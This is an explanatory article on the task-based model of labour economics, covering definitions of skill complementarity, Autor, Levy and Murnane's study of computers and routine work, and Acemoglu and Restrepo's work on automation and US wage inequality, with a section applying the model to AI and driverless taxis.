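# Complementary and substitutable skills: the task-based model of technological change and its application to AI

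## What it means for a technology to replace a skill or to complement it

The task-based model is a theory in labour economics about how new technology changes the demand for workers. It treats a job as a set of tasks, and economists use it to study which tasks machines take over and how this affects the value of the work that people still do. They developed it in the early 2000s to explain how computers had changed office and factory work, and now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). People often use its terms to predict that AI will "replace" some skills and "complement" others. But "complement" has several meanings in this literature, so a claim can be true under one meaning and false under another.

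### Tasks, skills and jobs

A task is a unit of work that produces output, such as reconciling an account. A skill is a worker's ability to do certain tasks. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, separates the two because a skill produces nothing until a worker applies it to a task, which is what employers pay for. The distinction matters when the tasks done by people with a given skill change. If a machine takes over some of those tasks, for example, workers keep the skill but have less use for it. Stephany and Teutloff (2022), in *What is the Price of a Skill?*, place tasks on the demand side of the labor market, as features of jobs, and skills on the supply side, as attributes of workers.

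A job usually combines several tasks, which together are called a task bundle. Some bundles are hard to break up. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) give the example of travel expenses, which most professionals claim themselves because only the traveller knows why each expense arose. A worker must be able to do every task in the job that no machine does, so the hardest remaining task limits who can apply.

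Within a single task, the model usually treats a worker and a machine as substitutes, and the firm uses whichever is cheaper. But a machine that does one task can raise the demand for workers in another. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) compares production to a checklist on an assembly line, where welding the chassis is no substitute for installing the brakes. If robots make welding cheaper and the factory sells more cars, it needs more brakes installed. Automation lowers demand for labour when machines take over tasks that people did (the displacement effect), and raises it in the remaining tasks when costs fall and output grows (the productivity effect). A skill is substitutable if workers use it in tasks the technology can do instead, and complementary if it contributes more to output when the technology gets cheaper or better.

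A machine that can do a task will not necessarily be used for it. Autor gives the example of Nissan, which used industrial robots extensively in Japan but far more sparingly in India, where the robots were just as capable but wages were about a tenth as high. Economists therefore use a separate term, exposure, for the share of a job's or workplace's tasks that a technology can do or speed up. High exposure does not by itself show whether the workers concerned gain or lose.

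### From education to tasks

Before the task model, economists usually explained technology's effect on pay with the theory of skill-biased technological change. It sorted workers by education, typically into a high-skilled and a low-skilled group, and treated technology as raising the productivity of one group more than that of the other. On this account, computers raised the productivity of educated workers most, so employers wanted relatively more of them and the pay gap between the two groups widened.

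The theory explained the widening wage gap between skilled and unskilled workers, but it could not easily explain why the real wages of less-educated workers in the United States stagnated or fell over several decades. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, point out that in the theory's standard form, a technology that makes skilled workers more productive always raises the real wages of unskilled workers too, even as inequality grows. A model with only two groups of workers also could not explain why employment grew in the best-paid and worst-paid occupations and shrank in those between.

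Autor's more basic objection is that the older models give each input a fixed role, so capital either complements a given type of labour or substitutes for it. Airport check-in machines do both. They hand out boarding passes and assign seats, which gate agents used to do, and the same technology lets gate agents find alternative flights quickly and issue new tickets. A model can capture this by sorting work by task, but not by sorting workers by education, because the technology replaces and complements the same people.

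The task model therefore treats the division of labour between people and machines as an outcome to explain. In Acemoglu and Autor's *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, each task goes to whichever input does it at the lowest cost, and the allocation shifts as costs and capabilities change. A technology can then raise total output while lowering the real pay of the workers it displaces, because those workers crowd into tasks at which they are less productive. Applying the model requires specifying which tasks a given technology can do. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2001) argued in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* that computers substitute for routine tasks, those that follow explicit rules a programmer could write down, and complement non-routine problem solving.

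The move to tasks made measurement harder. Surveys everywhere record workers' education but rarely their tasks, so researchers often work from descriptions of occupations or from the skills that employers list in job advertisements. Much of the confusion about complementarity comes from combining a theory about tasks with data about skills.

### Three meanings of complementarity

In the oldest sense, two inputs are complements in production if having more of one raises the marginal product of the other, meaning the output gained from one more unit of that other input. If output is Y = F(A, B), this means the cross-derivative ∂²Y/∂A∂B is positive. Ennen and Richter (2009), in *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, trace the idea in economics to Edgeworth in 1881. Economists also call such inputs q-complements, because the definition is stated in terms of quantities.

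A skill can also complement a technology in demand, meaning that employers want more of the skill when the technology gets cheaper. This is the kind of complementarity that matters to someone wondering whether cheaper AI will bring them more work, and it does not follow from complementarity in production. Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, notes that when production uses only two inputs, they must be complements in production and, with output held fixed, substitutes in demand. An additional machine makes each worker more productive, but a firm that keeps its output the same will use more machines and fewer workers when machines get cheaper.

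Whether labour gains overall depends on how much output grows. Hamermesh's formula for the two-input case, with constant returns to scale, can be written as:

% change in labour demand = (1 − s) × (σ − η) × % change in the price of capital

Here s is labour's share of costs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one input replaces the other when their relative price changes, and η is the percentage by which sales grow when the product's price falls by one percent. Suppose labour makes up 60 percent of costs, σ is 0.5, and machines become 10 percent cheaper. Production costs fall by about 4 percent. If η is 1.5, sales grow by 6 percent, substitution towards machines reduces the demand for labour by 2 percent, and the net effect is a 4 percent rise in that demand. If η is only 0.2, sales grow by 0.8 percent, the substitution effect is still 2 percent, and the demand for labour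 falls by 1.2 percent. The same technology therefore complements labour in the first case and replaces it in the second, because customers respond differently to the lower price. Stern (2008), in *Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity*, calls the comparison gross when output may change and net when it may not. He counts four concepts of substitution and complementarity in the literature and argues that none is the right one for every purpose.

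Recent work with online data most often uses a looser definition, in which two skills are complementary if they often appear together. Stephany and Teutloff measure a skill's complementarity by how many different skills, ideally valuable ones, a worker can combine it with. In *Complement or substitute?*, Mäkelä, Bone and colleagues (2024) drew up seven clusters of skills that earlier research regarded as complementary to AI and four that it regarded as substitutable. For each cluster, they coded whether a job posting listed at least one of its skills. The label "complementary" therefore comes from the earlier research, and the postings show how often employers ask for these skills.

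Two skills can appear together in job advertisements without being complements in either of the other senses. A small law firm might have 15 hours a week of courtroom argument and 25 hours of document search for property clients who never go to court. Neither task fills a week, but one person can do both, so the firm advertises a single job that lists both skills. An hour of search brings in $100 and an hour in court $300, whatever the amount of the other. The value of the week's work is therefore 100D + 300A, where D is hours of search and A is hours of argument, and the cross-derivative is zero. If search software becomes cheap, the firm stops paying a person for the 25 hours of search but still needs exactly 15 hours in court, so demand for courtroom argument does not rise.

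If the search instead turns up evidence for the firm's own trials, better search makes an hour of argument worth more, so the two are complements in production. Cheaper search may then increase courtroom work, if lower costs lead clients to bring more lawsuits, or reduce it, if the documents are so conclusive that both sides settle. The advertisement would list the same two skills in every case. In a large firm that employs specialists for each task, the skills could be strong complements and never appear in the same posting.

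The same difficulty arises in statistical tests. Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, examined how economists test whether management practices complement each other. Firms differ in how much they could gain from each practice, and researchers cannot observe these differences. If the firms that gain from one practice also tend to gain from another, the usual tests give biased answers. Athey and Stern's remedy requires some outside influence on firms' choices that is unrelated to these unobserved gains. Data on skills raise the same problem. Mäkelä and colleagues concede that a correlation across companies between AI hiring and other skills may reflect firms that need different combinations of skills and technology.

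### Reading demand and pay together

Since marginal products are hard to observe, economists look at employment and pay in a given kind of work. If employers want more of that work at any given wage, both rise, and if they want less, both fall. When employment and pay move in opposite directions, the supply of people able or willing to do the work must have changed, whether or not demand did.

Autor and Thompson argue that automation can itself change the supply of workers who can do a job. Their argument rests on expertise, the specialised knowledge that a task requires and that limits how many people can do it. If software takes over document search from trial lawyers, they are left with courtroom argument, which fewer people do well, so employment falls while pay rises. If software instead prepares the legal argument and leaves a person to file papers and keep clients informed, people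 with less training can do the job, and more of them enter it at lower pay.

| | Pay rises | Pay falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Employment rises** | More demand: the technology complements the work | Easier entry: the job needs less expertise |
| **Employment falls** | A narrower, more expert job | Less demand: the technology substitutes for the work |

The relevant changes in pay and employment are relative to the rest of the economy, because a boom raises both almost everywhere. Even then, the interpretation in each cell of the table is a presumption and may be wrong. An occupation might have fewer, better-paid workers because each has become so productive that fewer are needed to meet demand. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this possibility, but their model excludes it by assuming that demand for an occupation's output responds strongly to its price.

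Lower pay and lower employment do not prove that a machine took over any tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a tool that augments workers, making them better at their existing tasks, can reduce their real wages if demand for those tasks is inelastic, meaning that it grows little when the price falls. Licensing laws can also hide the effect of a technology. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues observe that an occupational licence may keep newcomers out even after AI has made the work easier, in which case entry and pay may change little.

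AI may also reduce the amount of work in an occupation while opening it to less-trained people. Both changes lower pay, but employment could rise, fall, or stay steady, even if both changes are large.

Online job postings provide only part of the evidence needed to tell whether a technology replaces a skill or complements it. They show in detail, and with little delay, which skills employers ask for, and they can reveal changes within an occupation whose title has stayed the same. They do not show whether the employer hired anyone or how many people already do the work. A firm that loses staff every few months advertises constantly without growing. Employers who cannot find a scarce expert may advertise for longer, so postings can rise in an occupation where employment is falling. Without information on pay, more frequent requests for a skill are equally consistent with the technology complementing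 that skill and with it making the work easier to enter.

Wages indicate how scarce a skill is relative to the demand for it, but higher pay alone doesn't show whether an occupation is growing or has become harder to enter. A skill premium is the difference in pay between otherwise similar jobs or workers with and without a given skill. It is hard to measure because workers are seldom similar in everything else. People choose the jobs in which they expect to do best, so the pay of those who use a skill is a poor guide to what others would earn by learning it. An occupation's average wage can also rise without anyone getting a raise, as when automation removes the lower-paid half of its jobs. Payroll records that follow the same people from year to year avoid this error.

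## Computers and routine work in the United States, 1960 to 1998

In the first large test of the task model, published in 2003, Autor and colleagues combined official descriptions of what people do in each occupation with four decades of data on how many people worked in it. They wanted to explain why industries and firms that adopted computers also employed more college graduates, a correlation economists already knew well. The theory of skill-biased technological change named this correlation but did not explain what computers do, or what people do with computers, that makes graduates more useful.

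### Rules that a programmer can write down

Autor and colleagues begin with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions punched into cards. A modern computer is far faster and cheaper, but it also follows stored instructions that specify what to do in every contingency. Such a computer can take over a task only if someone can write the instructions.

Many everyday tasks follow rules that nobody can state. Most adults can read a scrawled word or steer through a busy junction, but they cannot state the rules they follow, so a programmer has nothing to write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of a driver, whose skill cannot be replaced by schooling in the theory of the car. Such knowledge is called tacit. Autor and colleagues call tasks that rely on it nonroutine. A nonroutine task can still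 be frequent or dull. A taxi driver's day may be monotonous, but driving in traffic was nonroutine by their definition.

Autor, Levy and Murnane divided work into four kinds, based on whether it is routine and whether it is manual, and predicted how computers would affect each.

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| **Information work** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace much of the labour | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing others. Computers strongly complement the labour |
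| **Manual work** | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace much of the labour | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers have little effect either way |

The formal model leaves out nonroutine manual work because the theory yields no strong prediction about it. Below, "nonroutine" therefore means analytic work, such as testing a hypothesis, and interactive work, such as managing people.

### From cheaper computers to wages

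The model rests on three assumptions:

1. Computers substitute for people more readily in routine tasks than in nonroutine ones.
2. Routine and nonroutine tasks are imperfect substitutes for each other.
3. More routine input raises the marginal product of nonroutine input.

A simple production function satisfies all three:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β

Q is output, which sells at a price of one. L_R is routine labour, L_N is nonroutine labour, and C is computer capital, which firms can buy in any quantity at price ρ. β, which lies between zero and one, is the share of income that goes to nonroutine work. L_R and C are added together, so a unit of computer capital does the same work as a unit of routine labour. Autor and colleagues point out that the theory does not need an assumption this strong, but it shortens the algebra.

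Firms buy computer capital until one more unit adds only its price, ρ, to output. A unit of routine labour adds the same amount, so its wage, w_R, must also equal ρ. If w_R were higher, firms would replace routine workers with computers, and if it were lower, they would buy no computers. The routine wage was probably below ρ before computers spread, when they were too expensive to affect anyone's wage.

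Now let θ be the amount of routine input, from people and computers together, for each unit of nonroutine labour: θ = (L_R + C)/L_N. Each wage equals the marginal product of the work, which gives

w_R = (1−β) · θ^(−β) = ρ

w_N = β · θ^(1−β)

Solving the first line for θ gives θ = ((1−β)/ρ)^(1/β), so a one percent fall in ρ raises θ by about 1/β percent. Dividing the second line by the first gives w_N/w_R = θ · β/(1−β). This wage ratio is proportional to θ, so it also rises by about 1/β percent when the price of computers falls by one percent.

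Suppose β is 0.5 and the price of computer capital falls by half.

| | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine input per unit of nonroutine labour (θ) | 1 | 4 |
| Routine wage | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Nonroutine wage | 0.5 | 1 |
| Nonroutine wage divided by routine wage | 1 | 4 |

The routine wage halves because it falls with the price of the machine. The nonroutine wage doubles because each nonroutine worker now has four times as much routine input to work with. A lawyer, for example, can draw on a much more thorough search of earlier cases.

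These are wages per unit of work, and people differ in how many units of each kind they can supply. Each worker picks the task that pays them more, which depends on their comparative advantage, or how productive they are at nonroutine work relative to routine work. At the old wages, anyone who was better at routine work did it, but at the new wages, a worker stays in routine work only if they are more than four times as productive there as in nonroutine work.

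In a simple example, three workers can each supply one unit of routine work, and each earns 0.5 at the start. After the price falls, routine work pays only 0.25. The first worker can supply 0.8 units of nonroutine work instead, so they switch and earn 0.8. The second can supply only 0.3 units. They also switch, because 0.3 is more than 0.25, but they earn 40 percent less than before. The third can supply only 0.1 units, so they stay in routine work and lose half their pay. Moving into the work that computers complement is therefore the best response for many people, but it still leaves some of them worse off.

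The theory predicts that workers will move out of routine jobs, so people will do less routine work. It also predicts that the economy will use more routine input overall, because computers will add more than those workers had supplied.

Economists cannot observe the same economy with and without cheap computers, so Autor and colleagues derived predictions for industries that differ in β. As computer prices fall, industries that relied heavily on routine work should buy more computers, cut more routine labour and add more nonroutine labour than other industries. The prediction about nonroutine labour holds only if sales respond strongly enough to lower prices, as Hamermesh's formula implies. The model ensures this by assuming that the price elasticity of demand for each industry's product exceeds the elasticity of substitution between routine and nonroutine tasks, which is one.

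### Measuring tasks with a government dictionary

The task data came from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which the US Department of Labor first issued in 1939 to help employment offices match people to vacancies. Its examiners visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations on 44 scales. Autor and colleagues chose one scale for each kind of task:

- mathematical reasoning, for nonroutine analytic tasks
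- responsibility for directing, controlling and planning an activity, for nonroutine interactive tasks
- adaptability to work with set limits, tolerances or standards, for routine cognitive tasks
- finger dexterity, for routine manual tasks
- coordination of eye, hand and foot, for nonroutine manual tasks

They attached these ratings to workers aged 18 to 64 in the censuses of 1960 to 1990 and in the Current Population Survey, a large household survey, for 1980, 1990 and 1998. Because the ratings have no natural unit, they converted the scores into centile ranks in the 1960 distribution. The average for every task is therefore 50 in 1960, and an average of 55 in a later year means that the typical job in that year rated as high on the task as a job at the 55th centile in 1960.

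Between 1970 and 1998, nonroutine analytic input rose by 6.8 centiles and nonroutine interactive input by 11.5. Routine cognitive input fell by 8.7 centiles and routine manual input by 4.3, after both had risen during the 1960s. Most of the decline in routine input took place within industries, which suggests that it did not come mainly from customers turning to different products.

The scales are rough measures of the theory's categories. Precise or dexterous work need not follow rules that a programmer could write. For example, one of the Labor Department's examples of finger dexterity is packing eggs, fruit and vegetables for shipment. The dictionary also covered service occupations thinly. To check how much the choice of scales mattered, Autor and colleagues repeated their main test with composites of several scales for each kind of task. The broad pattern held, but the link between computers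 and routine cognitive work was now statistically significant only in the 1990s.

### Did the shift follow the computers?

Industries that were more routine-intensive in 1960 later adopted more computers. If routine tasks made up 10 percentage points more of one industry's work than another's in 1960, the share of its workers who used a computer in 1997 was, on average, about 13 points higher. However, routine intensity accounted for only a tenth of the variation in computer use between industries.

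For the main test, Autor and colleagues compared 140 industries to see whether task input changed more where computer use grew faster. They measured that growth from surveys in 1984 and 1997 that asked people whether they used a computer directly at work. They ran the comparison separately for each decade, with the 1960s as a check because few workplaces had computers then. If the same industries were already moving away from routine work in the 1960s, computers could hardly be the reason.

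| | 1960–70 | 1970–80 | 1980–90 | 1990–98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | 7.5 (5.3) | 9.1 (4.2) | 14.0 (5.0) | 12.0 (4.7) |
| Nonroutine interactive | 7.6 (6.6) | 10.8 (5.7) | 17.2 (6.3) | 14.8 (5.5) |
| Routine cognitive | −3.9 (4.5) | −11.0 (5.4) | −13.9 (5.7) | −17.6 (5.5) |
| Routine manual | 4.2 (3.5) | −6.6 (4.8) | −5.9 (5.6) | −24.7 (5.8) |

Standard errors are in parentheses. Dividing a coefficient by ten gives the extra change in task input, in centiles per decade, in an industry where computer use grew by 10 percentage points per decade more than in another. In the 1990s, routine cognitive input fell by about 1.8 centiles more in such an industry. Computer use grew by about 19 points per decade in the average industry, enough to account for nearly all of the 3.6-centile decline in routine cognitive input within industries in the 1990s.

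The coefficients have the predicted signs in every decade from the 1970s on, and none of those for the 1960s is statistically significant. This check is less convincing for nonroutine work than for routine work, because the 1960s coefficients for the two nonroutine tasks are about three quarters as large as those for the 1970s, and the standard errors are too large to distinguish the two decades. With the composite scales, the 1960s coefficient for interactive work becomes significant. Some of the industries that later computerised fastest may already have been adding managers and analysts for other reasons.

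Measuring computerisation by investment also gave similar results. National accounts record what each industry spent on computers and on other capital in every decade from the 1960s. Industries that invested more in computers per worker moved further away from routine tasks, while investment in other equipment and buildings explained little of the change. The effect therefore seems particular to computers, not common to all machinery.

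The mix of tasks could also shift because more people get degrees or more women enter management, even if employers' needs stay the same. Autor and colleagues therefore looked at changes among people with the same level of education. Between 1980 and 1998, high school graduates in rapidly computerising industries moved out of routine work and into interactive work, but not into analytic work, where the coefficient is almost exactly zero. Across all education groups, changes among people with the same schooling accounted for 78 percent of the computer-related growth in interactive tasks but only 24 percent of the growth in analytic tasks. Computerising industries therefore seem to have moved workers with a given level of education into dealing with people, and hired more educated workers to do the analysis.

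Much of the national shift towards interactive work came from a change in the jobs that women held. On the 1960 scale, women's average interactive input rose from 28 in 1970 to 60 in 1998, while men's rose only from 61 to 64. Separate estimates for men and women showed broadly the same links with computers, but for women the link with interactive tasks was not statistically significant, so the study could not firmly tie the largest change in the data to computers.

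### Changes inside an occupation

All of these comparisons hold each occupation's tasks fixed and count the people working in it, so they miss any change in the job itself. In 1976 the government's *Occupational Outlook Handbook* described secretaries as people who typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. By 2000 it described them as training new staff, doing research on the internet and taking on work that managers used to do.

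Autor and colleagues compared the dictionary's 1977 and 1991 editions to see whether other occupations had changed in the same way. Occupations where computer use grew faster lost more routine cognitive work (coefficient −18.2, standard error 3.3) and gained interactive tasks (5.7, standard error 1.9). The gain in analytic tasks was smaller and less certain, and routine manual work showed no link with computers.

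The examiners had revisited only the occupations they expected to have changed, which together employed 73 percent of workers. The study assumed that the others had stayed the same, so it probably missed a lot of change. Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2019), in *The Evolution of Work in the United States*, used the text of 7.8 million job advertisements published in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe* between 1950 and 2000. Words for routine cognitive tasks fell from 2.0 to 0.9 per thousand, and words for nonroutine analytic tasks rose from 2.9 to 5.5. The trends between occupations broadly matched those of the 2003 study, but 88 percent of the overall change in tasks took place within job titles.

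Advertisements have their own bias, since employers may describe the same job in more fashionable words. Still, the newspaper data support the direction of the shift without relying on government examiners, and they suggest that the dictionary understated its size. Autor and colleagues also cite a study by Alexandra Spitz, who had much more detailed data on tasks in Germany from 1979 to 1999 and likewise found that computers replaced repetitive work and complemented analytic and interactive work.

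### How much of the demand for graduates?

The study's best-known estimate is that computers' effect on tasks explains 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college graduates. Autor and colleagues first estimated how the share of graduates in an industry or occupation varies with its tasks. They then calculated how much computerisation had changed those tasks and how many more graduates the new mix would require. Finally, they compared the result with the growth in demand for graduates that other economists infer from employment and pay, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1.4 between workers with and without a college education.

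In their abstract, Autor and colleagues give the 60 percent figure for 1970 to 1998, but their calculation yields it only for 1980 to 1998, and only when changes within occupations are included. For 1970 to 1998, they could count only shifts between occupations, and the share is 20 to 25 percent. Their 2001 draft put it at 30 to 40 percent. The draft measured tasks with the dictionary's raw scores, while the published version uses centiles. They report that the results were qualitatively the same either way, but the headline share evidently depends on how it is calculated.

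The estimate is weakest for the part that arose within occupations. This part is almost half of the total in the abstract, almost 40 percent in the detailed calculation and more than half in the draft. All of these figures are based on the changes in tasks that the regressions predict computers would have caused. The changes that examiners recorded within occupations between 1977 and 1991 did not raise the demand for graduates, because average analytic requirements fell slightly and offset the decline in routine work. The predicted change is larger than the total change in the data, so either something else was pushing the other way or the regressions overstate the role of computers.

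Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because firms decide on computers and jobs together, and a firm that plans to reorganise may buy computers as part of the plan. Autor and colleagues acknowledge this and call the exercise "primarily illustrative". One can reasonably conclude from it that task changes were large enough to matter for graduates, but the precise share is much less certain.

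### Wages, and the trouble with the 1990s

The model predicts that routine wages should fall along with the price of computers and that nonroutine wages should rise. The 2003 study barely tests this prediction. Nearly all of its evidence concerns how much of each task people did, and pay enters only in the last step, as the gap between graduates and others. Krueger's earlier estimates of the extra pay of computer users do not test it either, since they do not measure the wage for routine work. Without that measure, the decline in routine work could in principle reflect workers' growing reluctance to do it or employers' falling need for it.

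Card and DiNardo (2002), in *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, argued that the timing of changes in wage inequality does not fit the view that computers caused them. Wage inequality in the United States rose steeply in the early 1980s and then levelled off in the 1990s, although computers kept getting better and cheaper. Economists who share this view attribute much of the earlier rise to other causes, particularly the falling real value of the minimum wage.

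The objection to the older theory also applies to the task model. In the worked example, every further fall in ρ widens the gap between the two wages. The data in the 2003 study raise the same problem. The move away from routine work was fastest in the 1990s, but relative demand for graduates grew by an estimated 2.8 log points (roughly percent) a year in that decade, compared with 4.7 in the 1980s, assuming an elasticity of 1.4. The task model explains a larger share of the growth in demand in the 1990s partly because there was less growth to explain.

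In *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality*, Autor, Katz and Kearney (2005) accepted that the slowdown was a puzzle for the older theory and suggested that a focus on tasks could explain it. If computers mainly replaced people with a middling education, comparing graduates with everybody else would miss most of what was happening. In the version they published in 2008, with data up to 2005, they found "limited support" for the claim that rising inequality had been a one-off event of the early 1980s. A more critical report from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, presents the task framework as a replacement that economists devised after the first theory had failed to explain wages in the 1990s and 2000s.

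Because economists adapted the theory to fit the 1990s, it needs support from other data on pay. In *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure*, an earlier draft of the newspaper study, Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2017) used a model of how workers choose occupations. They concluded that changes in the demand for tasks account for much of the growth since 1960 in the earnings gap between workers near the top and those near the bottom. This finding bears more directly on the theory, but it does not show that computers caused the change in demand.

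### The boundary in 2003 and in 2026

Autor and colleagues limited their list of what computers could not do to the technology of the time. They classed driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal check as nonroutine because nobody could "at present" describe the necessary vision and movement in rules. Very few programs could solve new problems or form a persuasive argument. They knew that engineers were working on pattern-recognition software, including neural networks, but judged that it had so far played little part in the computer revolution.

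One of these examples was already out of date. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described a neural network that banks were using to read several million checks a day. The network was trained on a large collection of examples, adjusting until its answers were mostly right, rather than programmed with the rules of handwriting. This method gets around Polanyi's obstacle because people who can't say how they do something can still provide examples of having done it. Nearly all current AI is based on the same method.

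As of 2026, machines do all three tasks. Large language models transcribe handwriting from a photograph and write persuasive arguments. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers in driverless cars. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities with the service.

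Whether a task is routine therefore no longer determines whether a machine can do it, and the 2003 predictions for particular kinds of work do not apply to AI. Computers were expected to complement legal writing and medical diagnosis because they could not do that work themselves. New technology also may not favour graduates. Computers were predicted to favour them because graduates had an advantage at the tasks left to people, but a machine that writes and reasons may leave people with different tasks.

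The economic reasoning holds whichever tasks machines can do, so L_R can be read as labour in those tasks and L_N as labour in the rest. Pay for a task still cannot stay above the cost of a machine that does it equally well, and people who lose work to machines still move to the tasks at which they have a comparative advantage. The remaining tasks still gain value if they use what the machine produces. But in the 2003 model only the price of the machine changes, while the list of tasks it can do stays fixed. AI changes the list as well, so a worker can go from benefiting from the technology to competing with it without any change in their skills.

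Price still matters once a machine can do the work. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. The division has other businesses, so these figures do not measure the cost of a ride. But they suggest that driverless taxis may still be where computers were before they became cheap, when a machine could do a task but was too expensive for its price to determine the wage for that task. If so, drivers' pay will depend on how quickly the cost of driverless taxis falls and on what other work the drivers can do.

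## Automation and the pay of US worker groups since 1980

Unlike the 2003 model, Acemoglu and Autor's 2011 model allows the set of tasks machines can do to grow, so it can show how pay changes when machines take over people's work. It also has three groups of workers, so pay in the middle can fall relative to pay at both ends. Acemoglu and Restrepo later extended this approach and tested it on almost four decades of American wages.

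### Three groups of workers on a line of tasks

The model arranges all the tasks in the economy on a line from 0 to 1, from the simplest to the most complex. Workers have low, middle or high skills, and any of them can do any task. But the more complex the task, the greater the advantage of high-skilled workers over middle-skilled workers, and of middle-skilled over low-skilled. Firms give each task to whoever does it most cheaply. Low-skilled workers therefore do the simplest tasks, high-skilled workers do the most complex, and middle-skilled workers do those in between. At the boundary between two groups, both can do the task at the same cost.

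In the simplest version, buyers spend the same amount on every task, so a group that does 30 percent of the tasks earns 30 percent of total income. The wage of group g is then

w_g = Y × S_g / N_g

where Y is total output, S_g is the group's share of tasks and N_g is the number of workers in it.

If machines become able to do a tenth of all tasks, from the middle of the line, middle-skilled workers lose those tasks and their wage falls relative to the other groups' wages. They are then the cheapest option for some tasks just beyond their old boundaries, so they take work from both neighbouring groups. In the invented example below, they gain 3 percent of all tasks from the low-skilled group and 2 percent from the high-skilled group. The average wage is 100 at the start.

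| | Low-skilled | Middle-skilled | High-skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Share of tasks before | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Share of tasks after | 27% | 35% | 28% |
| Wage before | 75 | 100 | 150 |
| Wage after, if machines cost 8% less than the workers they replace | 76 | 98 | 157 |
| Wage after, if machines cost about half as much | 81 | 105 | 168 |

In each case, the middle group's pay falls relative to that of both other groups. Whether the pay gap between high-skilled and low-skilled workers widens depends on how easily displaced workers can move into more complex or simpler work. If they are nearly as good as high-skilled workers at fairly complex tasks, they compete mostly with that group. Otherwise, they crowd into simpler work.

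### When a machine lowers real pay

In the example, the displacement effect is the fall in the middle group's share of tasks, and the productivity effect is the rise in output. The group's share falls by an eighth, so output must grow by about 14 percent to keep its wage from falling. If machines cost 8 percent less than the workers they replace, output grows by 12 percent and the wage falls. If they cost half as much, output grows by 20 percent and the wage rises. Machines that are only slightly cheaper than workers are therefore worse for those workers' pay than much cheaper machines that take over the same tasks.

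A technology that takes no tasks away from workers can instead raise all wages by the same proportion. Suppose it makes middle-skilled workers 25 percent more productive at all their tasks, and the division of tasks among the three skill groups stays the same. Output and all three groups' wages then rise by about 9 percent.

This result does not require equal spending on every task. Suppose production has constant returns to scale and one elasticity of substitution, σ, between all groups. If a group that earns a share s of total income becomes one percent more productive, its own wage changes by 1 − (1 − s)/σ percent, and every other group's wage rises by s/σ percent. The group's own wage falls only if σ is smaller than the share of income that goes to everyone else, which is the case of inelastic demand that Acemoglu and colleagues warn about. At the elasticity of 1.4 that economists often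 assume between graduates and other workers, both groups gain. It was therefore hard to explain with the older theory why real wages fell for some Americans, whereas in the task model automation with modest savings is enough to explain it.

The formula applies when each group's tasks are fixed. In Acemoglu and Autor's model, a group that becomes more productive can also take tasks from the groups just above or below it in skill, whose pay may then fall even though no machine has replaced them.

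### New tasks

If automation only removed tasks, labour's share of income would shrink steadily. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Acemoglu and Restrepo added a second kind of technological change, the creation of new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. These tasks give work back to people, which is called the reinstatement effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks and job titles explain about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2010, though a new job title may sometimes describe old work.

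Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, tried to measure both effects from industry data. They took the change in labour's share of each industry's income and subtracted the part they could attribute to the relative prices of labour and capital. They counted the remaining falls as displacement and the remaining rises as reinstatement. From 1947 to 1987 the two almost cancelled out, with displacement lowering the demand for labour by 0.48 percent a year and reinstatement raising it by 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017 displacement rose to 0.70 percent a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35 percent. Over those thirty years, the gap adds up to a loss of about 10 percent of labour demand.

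The method does not measure machines or tasks directly. If an industry's labour share falls because its firms gained the power to charge higher prices, the calculation counts the fall as automation. The method also assumes that no industry has both displacement and reinstatement within the same five years. When both happen, they partly offset each other, so the estimates of each are too low. The figures show more reliably that labour's position worsened after 1987 than how much of the change machines caused.

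### Measuring task displacement in 500 groups

In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo examined whose pay automation had lowered. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. They estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over since 1980 and compared the estimates with the change in each group's average hourly wage up to 2016.

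No survey records which tasks a group has lost, so the measure combines two clues. An industry that automates should pay out less of its income as wages, and the losses should fall on the people in its routine jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in the supplement to *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, give a formula that can be written as

task displacement of group g = Σ over industries i of ω_gi × (R_gi / R_i) × D_i

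- ω_gi is the share of the group's wages that it earns in industry i
- R_gi is the share of the group's wages in that industry that comes from routine jobs, and R_i is the same share for all the industry's workers
- D_i is the percentage fall in labour's share of the industry's income, or the part of that fall due to automation

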